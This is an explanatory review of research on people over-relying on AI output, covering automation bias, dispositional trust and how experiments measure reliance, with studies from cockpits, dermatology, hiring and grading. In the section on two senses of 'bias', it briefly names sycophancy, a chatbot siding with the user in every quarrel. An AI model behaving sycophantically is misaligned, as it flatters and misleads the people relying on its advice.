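# Over-reliance on AI output and the role of a person's general trust in automation

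## What do over-reliance, automation bias and trust in automation mean?

Over-reliance on AI means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong and the user could have rejected it. Psychologists and engineers studied the behaviour long before chatbots existed, mostly among pilots and plant operators who worked with automated alarms and autopilots. Some people over-rely far more than others. One possible explanation is general trust, a person's lasting readiness to trust automation or AI as a class, before using any particular system.

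Two travellers each ask a chatbot whether a passport with four months left will get them into Indonesia, which requires six. The chatbot tells both yes. One traveller books a flight for the following week. The other checks the immigration authority's website, finds the six-month requirement and renews the passport first. Both read the same wrong answer, so the system alone cannot explain why only one of them acted on it. The traveller who booked may have been in a hurry, may never have had trouble at a border, or may be readier to believe an answer from a computer.

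### Reliance and the two ways it fails

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an AI system's output. The term is neutral, since acting on a correct answer is usually sensible. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, distinguishes over-reliance, which is accepting incorrect advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. The traveller who booked the flight over-relied. If the chatbot had given the six-month rule and the traveller had ignored it, that would have been under-reliance, and the result at the border would have been the same.

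In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley drew much the same distinction for automation in general, between what they called misuse and disuse. Misuse meant over-reliance, which can lead operators to stop monitoring a system properly or to make biased decisions. Disuse meant neglecting automation that would have helped. They found that false alarms commonly cause disuse, because an operator who has answered a string of them may ignore the real one. They also warned that large differences between individuals make it hard to predict who will use automation.

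The condition that the user could have rejected the output matters because a person with no knowledge of the subject, no other source and no time has little choice but to accept the answer or go without one. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who accepts insecure code from a language model despite having the expertise to act differently. It also cites the lawyers who filed a court brief containing six cases that a language model had invented. They could have found that none of the six existed by searching any case-law database. Ibrahim and colleagues treat over-reliance as typically unintentional, and nobody in these examples set out to hand over responsibility.

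### Automation bias and the cockpit studies

Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output over contrary evidence or one's own correct judgment. It is one of several causes of over-reliance, since a person can also accept a wrong answer through haste or ignorance. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea in the 1990s through experiments on flying. *Automation bias*, a study of airline-type cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes people using automated cues as a shortcut, a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Current writing on AI often uses the term more loosely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies it to any tendency of users to rely too much on AI systems.

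Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error happens when someone follows a wrong directive without checking it, or despite evidence against it. An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. Booking the flight to Indonesia was a commission error. A tenant would make an omission error if they asked a chatbot to check a lease for unfair terms and overlooked one because the reply did not mention it.

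Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights, in which they tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty directions, and that the other instruments were always right. The aid gave no alert for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, and students without it missed 0.18. For six other events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these six recommendations. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

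Students who had the aid still did better overall. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students who used only the instruments. Removing the aid would therefore have been a poor remedy, even though it introduced errors that hardly occurred without it. Students estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they followed it even when it contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate.

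In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka tested whether a second crew member would catch the errors. Pairs did no better than people working alone. Telling students about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

Professional pilots can also over-rely on automation, even though they have more to lose in their work than students at a joystick. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a test in which pilots received a false warning of an engine fire. Nearly all of the pilots shut the engine down, even though the experimenters had reminded them of five other indicators that a real fire would set off.

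### From alarms to fluent prose

The students in Skitka's experiment could check the unreliable aid against a reliable instrument on the same screen. Chatbot users usually have to leave the conversation to find a comparable check. A chatbot's output is also harder to judge than an alarm, which is either on or off. A paragraph from a language model can be right in three sentences and wrong in the fourth, or it can address a question with no single correct answer.

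Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the style of the text makes this worse. Language models present invented material in the same confident prose as accurate material, often with the citations and orderly structure that readers associate with experts, and users may take the polish as a sign of reliability. Because one system answers questions on nearly everything, good answers on one subject can also make it seem competent on all the others. Ibrahim and colleagues also reviewed 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. They found that cases involving over-reliance rose as AI spread and made up a sustained share of the total over the past decade. Reported incidents are a rough guide at best, since most wrong answers that people accept never reach a database.

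### Trust as an attitude

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that still supplies the field's standard definition, distinguishes trust from actions such as booking the flight, as the traveller did. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Uncertainty and vulnerability are both necessary. Nobody has to trust a calculator to add two and two, because the result is not in doubt, and trust hardly matters when a wrong answer would do no harm.

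Lee and See treat this attitude as one step in a sequence taken from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. The traveller believes that chatbots are well informed about travel (belief), feels comfortable depending on this one (trust), decides to follow its answer (intention) and books (reliance).

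The sequence can break down at any step. An operator may trust an automated controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect what people do. People sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust, as Raees and Papangelis point out. *Trust Us*, a paper that sets out a simple model of trust in AI, adds perceived risk to the sequence. In this model, a person forms an intention by weighing the attitude against the risk. Someone who generally trusts chatbots might therefore accept a recipe from one without checking it, but still check a drug dose elsewhere.

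A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what people did. Its scores may predict over-reliance, but researchers need to show that they do.

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can actually do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities. In one of their examples, the automated navigation on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the crew did not intervene while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They also describe trust as more or less specific. Someone with highly specific trust relies on a system for some functions and not for others, and adjusts as conditions change. A general readiness to trust technology is about as unspecific as trust can be, which is one reason to suspect that it could mislead people about individual answers.

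### Three layers of trust

Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir gave the field its most widely used map of where trust comes from. They reviewed 101 papers on trust in automation from 2002 to 2013 and sorted the influences into three layers:

- Dispositional trust is what a person brings along: a lasting tendency to trust automation, whatever the system.
- Situational trust depends on the circumstances of the moment, such as how hard the task is.
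- Learned trust comes from experience, above all experience of the system in question.

Pak (2017) notes in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* that the framework ties dispositional trust to characteristics such as age and culture, and situational trust to features of the task and the system. The traveller's trust in the chatbot would have come from all three layers: a general faith in computers, the pressure of a cheap fare about to expire, and perhaps a dozen earlier questions the chatbot had answered well.

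General trust, also called dispositional trust or propensity to trust, is the layer of trust most relevant to the question of who over-relies most. It differs from system trust, which is trust in a particular system and changes with experience of it. Researchers measure general trust with questionnaires, preferably before people have seen the system. Lee and See, drawing on research about trust between people, note that a general disposition to trust matters most when a situation is ambiguous and less as a relationship develops. If the same holds for AI, general trust should matter most for new users and on unfamiliar tasks.

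People with high general trust will not necessarily do worse. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who had scored people on their potential for complacency about automation. In the condition where the automation's reliability stayed constant, the high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and the low scorers 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, as some studies of trust between people also indicate. This result comes from one condition of one experiment with a simple monitoring task, so it is weak evidence, but it does show that the link between general trust and over-reliance needs testing.

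*Trust in AI Revisited* (2026) observes that much of the discussion of trust in AI relies on models from research on older automation, and that these models are still largely theoretical and insufficiently validated.

### Two senses of "bias"

Automation bias is a user's bias towards a machine's output, whereas "biased AI" refers to bias in the output itself. For example, a system that ranks job applicants may favour men over equally qualified women, or a chatbot may take the user's side in every quarrel the user describes, which researchers call sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues list uncritical acceptance of sycophantic or biased advice on relationships and careers among the short-term harms of over-reliance.

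Automation bias and slanted output often occur together, but either can exist without the other. A manager with a strong automation bias who works from a slanted ranking will probably end up with a slanted shortlist, even if the manager would have chosen fairly alone. But the chatbot's answer about Indonesia was wrong without being slanted towards anyone, and a manager who checks every application may catch the slant in the ranking. Bias susceptibility here means how far wrong or slanted AI output draws a person's judgment towards it. Slanted output is harder for the user to detect, because a ranking or a piece of advice seldom contains a single false statement that a search could expose.

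### Predictor, moderator, mediator

Claims that trust "plays a role" in over-reliance can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

A predictor is a variable that helps to forecast another. In Skitka's study, students who believed that the aid made them more accurate also followed more of its wrong directives. The belief predicts these errors statistically, but it may not have caused them. Skitka asked about it only after the flights, so the students' own conduct could have influenced their answers. The belief also concerned one particular aid, so it does not measure general trust.

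A moderator changes the size of another variable's effect. In an invented example, wrong AI answers lower quiz scores by 30 points among people with high general trust and by 10 points among people with low general trust, so general trust moderates the harm from AI errors. To show moderation, an experimenter has to vary whether the AI is right or wrong and compare the effect at different levels of trust. Finding that trusting people score lower overall would not be enough, because they might score lower even without AI.

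A mediator is a step through which one thing brings about another. Lee and See treat trust as a mediator between a person's beliefs about a system and the intention to rely on it. General trust would come earlier in such a chain. For example, a person who trusts technology in general may quickly come to trust a new chatbot, check its answers less and so miss its mistakes. Trust in the chatbot and reduced checking would then be the mediators. To support that account, researchers would have to measure both mediators as well as general trust and missed mistakes.

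## How do experiments separate over-reliance from sensible reliance?

How often people agree with an AI system does not show whether they over-rely on it. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that makes ten yes-or-no recommendations, seven of them right, and a person who accepts seven of the ten, an agreement rate of 70%. All ten decisions are correct if the person accepts exactly the seven right recommendations, but only four are correct if the person accepts the three wrong ones and four of the right ones.

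Experimenters therefore have to know which outputs are right, and count acceptance separately for each kind. This gives two follow rates, usually written H and F (for "hits" and "false alarms"):

H = right outputs accepted ÷ right outputs shown

F = wrong outputs accepted ÷ wrong outputs shown

A high F indicates over-reliance and a low H indicates under-reliance. Skitka's students followed about 65% of the aid's wrong directives, so their F was about 65%. These measures work best when every output is clearly right or wrong. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly studied such tasks, and that the open-ended text of generative AI may need different measures.

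Most AI systems make too few errors for a short experiment to capture many by chance, so researchers deliberately include wrong advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) showed each of 223 dermatologists 24 images of skin lesions with AI assessments, five of which were wrong. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) used a model that spotted fake hotel reviews with 86% accuracy, but they chose 16 reviews on which it was wrong half the time. Dermatologists who accepted every assessment would have been right 79% of the time, and review readers 50%. Following the AI's advice at the same rate is therefore a much worse sign in the hotel experiment.

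### When people see the advice

In the most common design, participants answer first, then see the AI's advice, then give a final answer. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this design. It is valuable because it shows whether participants adopted the AI's answer or already agreed with it. As Schemmer and colleagues point out, someone who ends up sharing the AI's wrong answer may have held it from the start.

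The dermatology data show how much this matters. The doctors received wrong advice in 1,115 cases, and in 625 of those (56%) their final answer was also wrong. But in 543 of the 625 their first answer had been wrong as well, before they saw any advice. They abandoned a right answer in only 82 cases. (Küper and colleagues scored ratings near the middle of the scale as wrong, so some of the 625 were undecided doctors who did not share the AI's view.)

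One drawback of asking participants for a first answer before showing them the advice is that they may cling to it. Schoeffer and colleagues add that many real decisions involve no independent first answer. They prefer to show participants the task and the advice at once. This is closer to how people use a chatbot, but researchers can't tell what a given participant would have answered alone. A comparison group without AI, such as Skitka's gauges-only group, shows how people perform alone, but only on average.

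A third design lets participants choose whether to consult the AI. In Shaw and Nave's (2026) *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, participants could open a chatbot whose answers to reasoning problems were sometimes deliberately wrong. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, participants in the first study opened it on more than half of the trials, and on those trials they followed over 90% of its right answers and about 80% of its wrong ones. Trust may affect both whether people open the chatbot and whether they accept its answer, so an analysis limited to opened chats could miss part of trust's influence.

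### Measures that use the first answer

When answers lie on a numerical scale, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first answer toward the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the two. A dermatologist who first rates a lesion at 40 out of 100 for malignancy, sees an AI rating of 80 and moves to 60 scores 0.5. A score of 0 means the advice changed nothing, 1 means the person fully adopted it, and a negative score means they moved away from it. The score is undefined when the first answer equals the advice and can be extreme when the two are close. Küper and colleagues capped it at −1 and 1. The score also doesn't reflect whether the advice was right, so researchers have to average it separately for right and wrong advice.

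For answers that are simply right or wrong, Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures that ten of the 22 reviewed experiments have taken up at least in part:

relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong first answer to right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

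Both measures range from 0 to 1, and a person who judged advice perfectly would score 1 on each. Neither measure counts cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start.

Either of these measures is easy to misread without the other. In the hotel experiment, participants who saw advice without explanations had a relative self-reliance of 72%, which Schemmer and colleagues took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But these participants switched to right advice in 30% of eligible cases (their relative AI reliance) and to wrong advice in 28%. We would expect similar rates from people who usually keep their first answer whatever the AI tells them. Adding explanations raised relative AI reliance to 39% and left self-reliance at 69%. This widened the gap between the two kinds of switch, although the evidence for the rise in relative AI reliance was borderline (p = 0.05).

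The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that used examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance. Participants had become more willing in general to switch to the AI's answer, which helped when the AI was right and hurt when their own initial answer was right.

Among the dermatologists, relative AI reliance was 10% and relative self-reliance was 86%. This means they switched to right advice in 10% of eligible cases and to wrong advice in 14%. Yet their weight of advice was slightly higher for right advice. The measures can differ partly because the weight of advice also counts a move from 70 to 80, which leaves the diagnosis unchanged. They can also differ because relative AI reliance covers only images the doctor first got wrong, while relative self-reliance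 covers only those the doctor first got right.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, a standard method in research on perception, separates a person's ability to tell right from wrong output from their general readiness to accept it. It assumes that each output leaves an impression of how sound it is, that right outputs leave a better impression on average, and that the person accepts whatever exceeds a personal cut-off. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average impressions left by right and wrong output. The criterion (c) is the position of the cut-off, measured from the midpoint between them:

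d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes roughly 1. A d′ of 0 means the person accepts right and wrong output equally often. A negative c means the person leans toward accepting output, and a positive c means they lean toward rejecting it.

Take two invented users:

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
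| Follows right answers (H) | 95% | 75% |
| Follows wrong answers (F) | 80% | 40% |
| z(H) | 1.645 | 0.674 |
| z(F) | 0.842 | −0.253 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Criterion (c) | −1.24 | −0.21 |

User A accepts twice as many wrong answers as user B, mainly because A's criterion is much more lenient. Their sensitivities are close. If A kept the same sensitivity but adopted B's criterion, A would follow about 73% of right answers and 42% of wrong ones, almost exactly as B does. Making A more sceptical would therefore prevent many errors, but A would also reject a good deal of correct output.

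In real data, people can instead lean towards their own answers. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted people's own judgment, they adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, meaning that people were weak at telling right advice from wrong and strongly favoured their own answers. The figures cover only disagreements, so they are not directly comparable with those of users A and B.

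Accuracy can stay the same even when people's criterion shifts. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Participants who received AI recommendations were about as accurate as those who worked alone, but they needed less evidence to say a theme was present. H and F describe success at finding themes in this study but acceptance of AI output in the two-user example, so readers have to check which kind of d′ an experiment reports.

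Short experiments can produce rates of 0% or 100%, where z is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses it in a study of whether people can recognise AI teammates. The correction can mislead when the numbers of right and wrong outputs differ. Someone who accepts all 19 right outputs and all five wrong ones has shown no discrimination, but the corrected rates are 97.5% and 91.7%, which give a d′ of 0.58. The correction therefore overstates discrimination among users who accept everything. Showing equal numbers of right and wrong outputs avoids this error.

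### When accepting a wrong answer is sensible

A low criterion can be sensible if the AI is right often enough. Suppose that users A and B face two-option questions, so that rejecting a wrong answer yields the right one. If the AI is right 80% of the time, user A gets 80% of the questions correct and user B gets 72%. If the AI is right half the time, user A gets 57.5% and user B gets 67.5%. The two users do equally well when the AI is right two-thirds of the time.

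In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object on similar grounds to treating every accepted error as over-reliance. They describe experiments in which people with AI help did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. This suggests that the people with AI help should have followed it more. Yet most of their lost performance came from accepting wrong recommendations, which the usual definition counts as over-reliance.

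Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when it disagrees with their own judgment. They compare each person with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often but picks the best occasions to do so. Discrimination loss is how much worse the person performs than this ideal. Reliance loss is what the ideal decision-maker still loses by following the AI too often or too seldom.

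Their framework suits an employer who wants the best overall results. Counting individual errors is still useful for studying who accepts wrong output, provided that the experiment gave people some way to detect it, a limit Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge. If errors are random and undetectable, the best policy is to follow whichever is more accurate on average, the person or the AI, and accept the resulting mistakes.

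### Testing whether trust is a moderator

Researchers can put trust into the same analysis with a regression that predicts each decision to accept or reject:

logit P(accept) = b0 + b1·Right + b2·Trust + b3·Right×Trust

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, P ÷ (1 − P). "Right" is 1 for right output and 0 for wrong output. "Trust" is a questionnaire score, rescaled so that 0 is the average and each unit is one standard deviation. The coefficients then have these meanings:

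- b0 is how readily a person of average trust accepts wrong output.
- b1 is how much more readily that person accepts right output, and so reflects the ability to tell the two apart.
- b2 is how much each extra unit of trust raises acceptance of wrong output.
- b3 is how much each extra unit of trust widens or narrows the gap between right and wrong output.

The effect of trust on acceptance is b2 when the output is wrong and b2 + b3 when it is right. If b2 is positive and b3 is zero, trust raises acceptance of right and wrong output alike. A negative b3 would mean that more trusting people are worse at telling right output from wrong, and a positive b3 would mean that they are better at it. Because each participant makes many decisions, the full model also needs terms for differences between people and between questions.

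If user B has average trust and user A scores one unit higher, the four coefficients are about −0.41, 1.50, 1.79 and 0.05. Trust has a large effect on acceptance, but b3 is close to zero, even though the extra trust adds 40 percentage points to the acceptance of wrong answers and only 20 to the acceptance of right ones. User B already accepted 75% of right answers, which left little room for an increase, and the logit scale allows for this ceiling. A version of the model that uses z in place of the logit also allows for it. In that version, b1 is d′ at average trust and b3 is the change in d′ with each unit of trust. User A discriminates slightly worse than user B in the z version and slightly better in the logit version, so a difference this small means nothing.

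Experimenters can randomly assign right and wrong output, but not a person's lasting level of general trust. Even a large b2 could therefore reflect something that accompanies trust, such as knowing little about the subject.

### The accuracy trap

Many researchers analyse whether the user's final answer was correct rather than whether the user accepted the AI's output. Accuracy is the most widely reported measure in the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, used in 16 of the 22. When accuracy is the outcome measure, an interaction between trust and AI correctness appears even if trust only raises acceptance, whether or not the AI is correct.

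On two-option questions, a user's accuracy is H, the rate of accepting right output, when the AI is right, and 1 − F, where F is the rate of accepting wrong output, when it is wrong. User A scores 95% with right output and 20% with wrong output, a drop of 75 points. User B scores 75% and 60%, a drop of 15. The two users are about equally good at recognising AI errors, even though the larger drop makes it look as if trust had impaired user A's ability to cope with them.

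The algebra is short. When the AI is wrong, a correct answer requires rejection, which reverses the sign of the trust effect, so trust changes the logit of accuracy by −b2. When the AI is right, trust changes it by b2 + b3. The interaction in the accuracy model is the difference between the two:

(b2 + b3) − (−b2) = 2·b2 + b3

Even if b3 is zero, the interaction is twice b2. For users A and B, the interaction is about 3.6, and nearly all of it comes from b2.

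Such a result, as in the earlier quiz example, shows that AI errors harm trusting users more, and in that sense trust is a moderator. It does not show that trusting people are worse at telling right output from wrong, which would require an analysis of acceptance and a negative b3. The distinction affects the remedy, because people who accept output too readily need different help from people who cannot recognise an error.

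Overall accuracy can also mislead. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that when people cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones at all, their expected accuracy still rises linearly with the share they accept, as long as the AI is right more than half the time. If the AI is right 70% of the time, raising acceptance from 50% to 90% lifts expected accuracy from 50% to 66% without any improvement in judgment.

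*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding written explanations to AI advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. A separate test looked at whether the explanations affected acceptance of right and wrong advice differently, and found no reliable sign that they did. The paper warns against reading the gain as evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

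### Why interactions need large samples

An interaction is a difference between two differences, so its estimate combines the random error of both. If an experiment divides people equally into four groups, by high or low trust and by right or wrong AI output, the estimate of the interaction has twice the standard error of the estimate for trust alone. Detecting an interaction as large as the trust effect therefore takes four times as many people as detecting the trust effect itself, and detecting an interaction half that size takes sixteen times as many.

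Showing everyone both right and wrong output reduces the problem, because each person serves as their own comparison. But the number of planted errors then limits precision. If someone's true follow rate on wrong output is 40%, an estimate based on five errors has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. Random error in the trust questionnaire makes the interaction even harder to detect.

Few experiments choose their sample size to detect an interaction. Küper and colleagues aimed for 200 dermatologists, based on calculations for an overall regression and a simple comparison of right and wrong advice, not an interaction. A null result for the interaction from such a sample may only mean that the study was too small. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the interaction between explanations and AI correctness was 0.143 with a standard error of 0.165. The 95% confidence interval runs from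 about −0.18 to 0.47, which is consistent with anything from a slight loss to a substantial gain in people's ability to tell right advice from wrong.

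## How readily do people accept wrong or biased AI output?

Published rates of accepting wrong AI output range from about one case in seven, for dermatologists in a study by Küper and colleagues, to about four in five, for chatbot users in a study by Shaw and Nave. How much people knew beforehand and whether they had already committed to an answer probably explain part of the gap. Most such experiments also require an answer, whereas in ordinary life people can decide they don't know.

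### When people can say "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Text on the internet rarely mentions such details, and the language model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all the questions wrong. For example, its answer for the car Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway* was a Fiat 500, but she drives a Toyota Aygo.

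In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. The tool had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Marcoccia and colleagues repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. This time, people without the AI declined 44% of the questions and people who could consult it declined 3%.

The other three experiments also offered half the participants money for accuracy. These participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question.

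| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

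People answered more questions when AI was available, but got fewer right. In experiment 3, the unpaid participants answered 40% of the questions wrongly without AI and 87% with it. On balance, 30 percentage points of that rise came from questions they would otherwise have left unanswered, and 17 from questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. The 17 points are the clearer sign of over-reliance, because people could do better than the AI on those questions from memory, by guessing or by looking the answer up.

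Experiment 2 also asked people to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The average rating was 30 without AI and 76 with it among unpaid participants, and 38 and 74 among paid participants. Since a wrong answer cost as much as a right one earned, answering made sense only for someone more than 50% sure. If the ratings are treated as probabilities, paid participants with AI had good reason, given their confidence, to answer nearly every question, but they were right 17% of the time. They erred more in judging how likely their answers were to be right than in deciding to give them.

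Payment helped a little. Paid participants consulted the AI less often (for 4.5 of the six questions in experiment 3, compared with 5.3 among unpaid participants), and their accuracy with AI was five to seven points higher in all three experiments. In experiments 3 and 4, which repeated the payment rule at every question, they also declined more often, but still on only 7–8% of questions, against about 40% for paid participants without AI. Going by the averages in experiment 3, people would have lost about 36 cents each under the payment rule with AI and 3 cents without it. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that access to AI would weaken payment's effect on willingness to decline, but found no reliable sign of this in any of the three experiments.

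Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation, because the AI was nearly always wrong. That conclusion is too strong. The participants didn't know the AI was wrong, and someone used to chatbots that answer most factual questions correctly has some reason to prefer a chatbot's answer to none. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers fall as much when the AI is usually right. They also didn't measure trust, so it's unclear whether the more trusting participants were the ones who stopped saying "I don't know".

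### Slanted recommendations

Biased output is harder to check than a fact like what Monica drives, which anyone can find out by watching the film. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues studied biased output by having 528 people in the United States screen résumés for 16 occupations, half high-status and half low-status.

In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two White candidates and two Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates were about equally qualified. The fifth candidate was plainly unsuitable and was included to catch inattentive participants. Because participants had to choose three people, they usually picked more from one group than the other, and Wilson and colleagues modelled how often they favoured White candidates. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control their bias.

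For high-status jobs, participants favoured White candidates 49% of the time, both without AI advice and when the AI recommended one White and one non-White candidate. This rose to 75% with a moderately biased AI, which favoured White candidates about 74% of the time to match the researchers' tests of real language models. Participants favoured White candidates 90% of the time when the AI recommended only White candidates, and 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates. Their choices closely matched the moderate bias and were slightly less skewed than the most extreme recommendations.

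The study's design made it unusually easy for the AI to influence choices. Because the four candidates were equally good, participants could use the recommendation to break the tie without choosing a worse candidate. It is unknown how often they would have followed the AI if it had recommended someone over a clearly better candidate. But real applicants are often close in quality too, and repeatedly breaking ties in favor of the same group is discrimination even if no single choice looks wrong.

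Wilson and colleagues also looked for ways to reduce the effect. Some participants took an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise that measures how readily people link racial groups with high or low status, before the résumé task, and others took it afterwards. Those who took it first chose candidates who went against racial stereotypes about 13% more often. This is weak evidence for a remedy, because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and the reported effect concerned which candidates people preferred for high- and low-status jobs, not how closely they followed the AI.

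Neither participants' test scores nor their hiring experience helped predict their choices. Their opinion of the AI did, but unevenly. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant shifted their choices by only 4% on average when extremely biased recommendations matched common stereotypes, but by 49% when the bias contradicted those stereotypes. They may have noticed bias mainly where they expected it. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor followed them in some conditions. These ratings concern one system, so they do not measure general trust.

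### Errors that outlast the AI

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had earlier found that people can carry a biased AI's errors into work they do alone. Participants diagnosed a fictitious disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in images of invented tissue samples. Some participants saw an AI's diagnosis in a label above each image. The label was always wrong for images with a 40/60 split of cells and right for every other mix. People without the AI rarely misjudged the 40/60 images, so the error was easy to spot.

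In the second experiment, with 199 people, participants with the AI misjudged 35% of the 40/60 samples, compared with 6% for those without it. After the AI's labels were removed, the people who had seen them still misjudged 18%, compared with 5% in the other group. In the third experiment, the error rate was 37% with the AI and 33% after its removal. The same people tended to misread perfectly balanced samples in the direction of the AI's errors, although the AI had never labelled such a sample for them. This suggests that they had learned a wrong rule and were not merely slow to start paying attention again.

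Practicing without the AI first didn't protect people from its mistakes. In the third experiment, the error rate of people who started alone rose from 7% to 37% when the AI's labels appeared. Noticing the AI's mistakes wasn't enough either. About 81% of participants reported noticing some, so the errors can't all have come from people who noticed none. Vicente and Matute describe the influence as long-term, but the later rounds without AI took place in the same session, so the experiments show only that the influence lasts a short time after the advice stops.

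Participants varied widely around these averages. In the second experiment, the AI group's error rate had a mean of 35% and a standard deviation of 39 points, which implies that many participants copied few of the AI's errors while others copied most of them. In the first two experiments, people who made more of these errors also reported more trust in AI in healthcare (correlations of 0.47 and 0.49), but in the third the correlation was only 0.08. Vicente and Matute asked about trust only after the task, as Skitka did, so it is unclear whether trust influenced the errors or the reverse.

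### Professionals reviewing AI output

Students and online volunteers may have little reason to check AI output carefully. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested 1,339 Greek teachers on a task from their own work. Each teacher graded a student's exercise that already carried a grade of 5 out of 10, randomly attributed to either a colleague or an AI system. A checklist marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so the fair grade was easy to work out. It was 8 in one version of the exercise and 2 in the other, so the 5 was either too harsh or too lenient.

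When the 5 was too harsh, teachers' own grades were on average 1.38 points from the fair grade if they were told the 5 came from a colleague, and 1.58 points if they were told it came from an AI. After adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too lenient, the gaps were 1.93 points for a colleague and 1.81 for an AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimate for the lenient version is imprecise (95% confidence interval −0.63 to 0.41), but a combined analysis found that the label's effect differed between the two versions.

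The attached grade affected teachers' marks more than whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a colleague. A teacher who kept the 5 would have been three points out, so a gap of 1.4 to 1.9 points means that roughly half of the planted error or more remained, even with the checklist in view and when the error supposedly came from a colleague. The experiments on films, hiring and tissue samples did not include a human adviser, so some of the deference they found may be deference to advice in general.

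In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. Visual explanations did not remove the effect.

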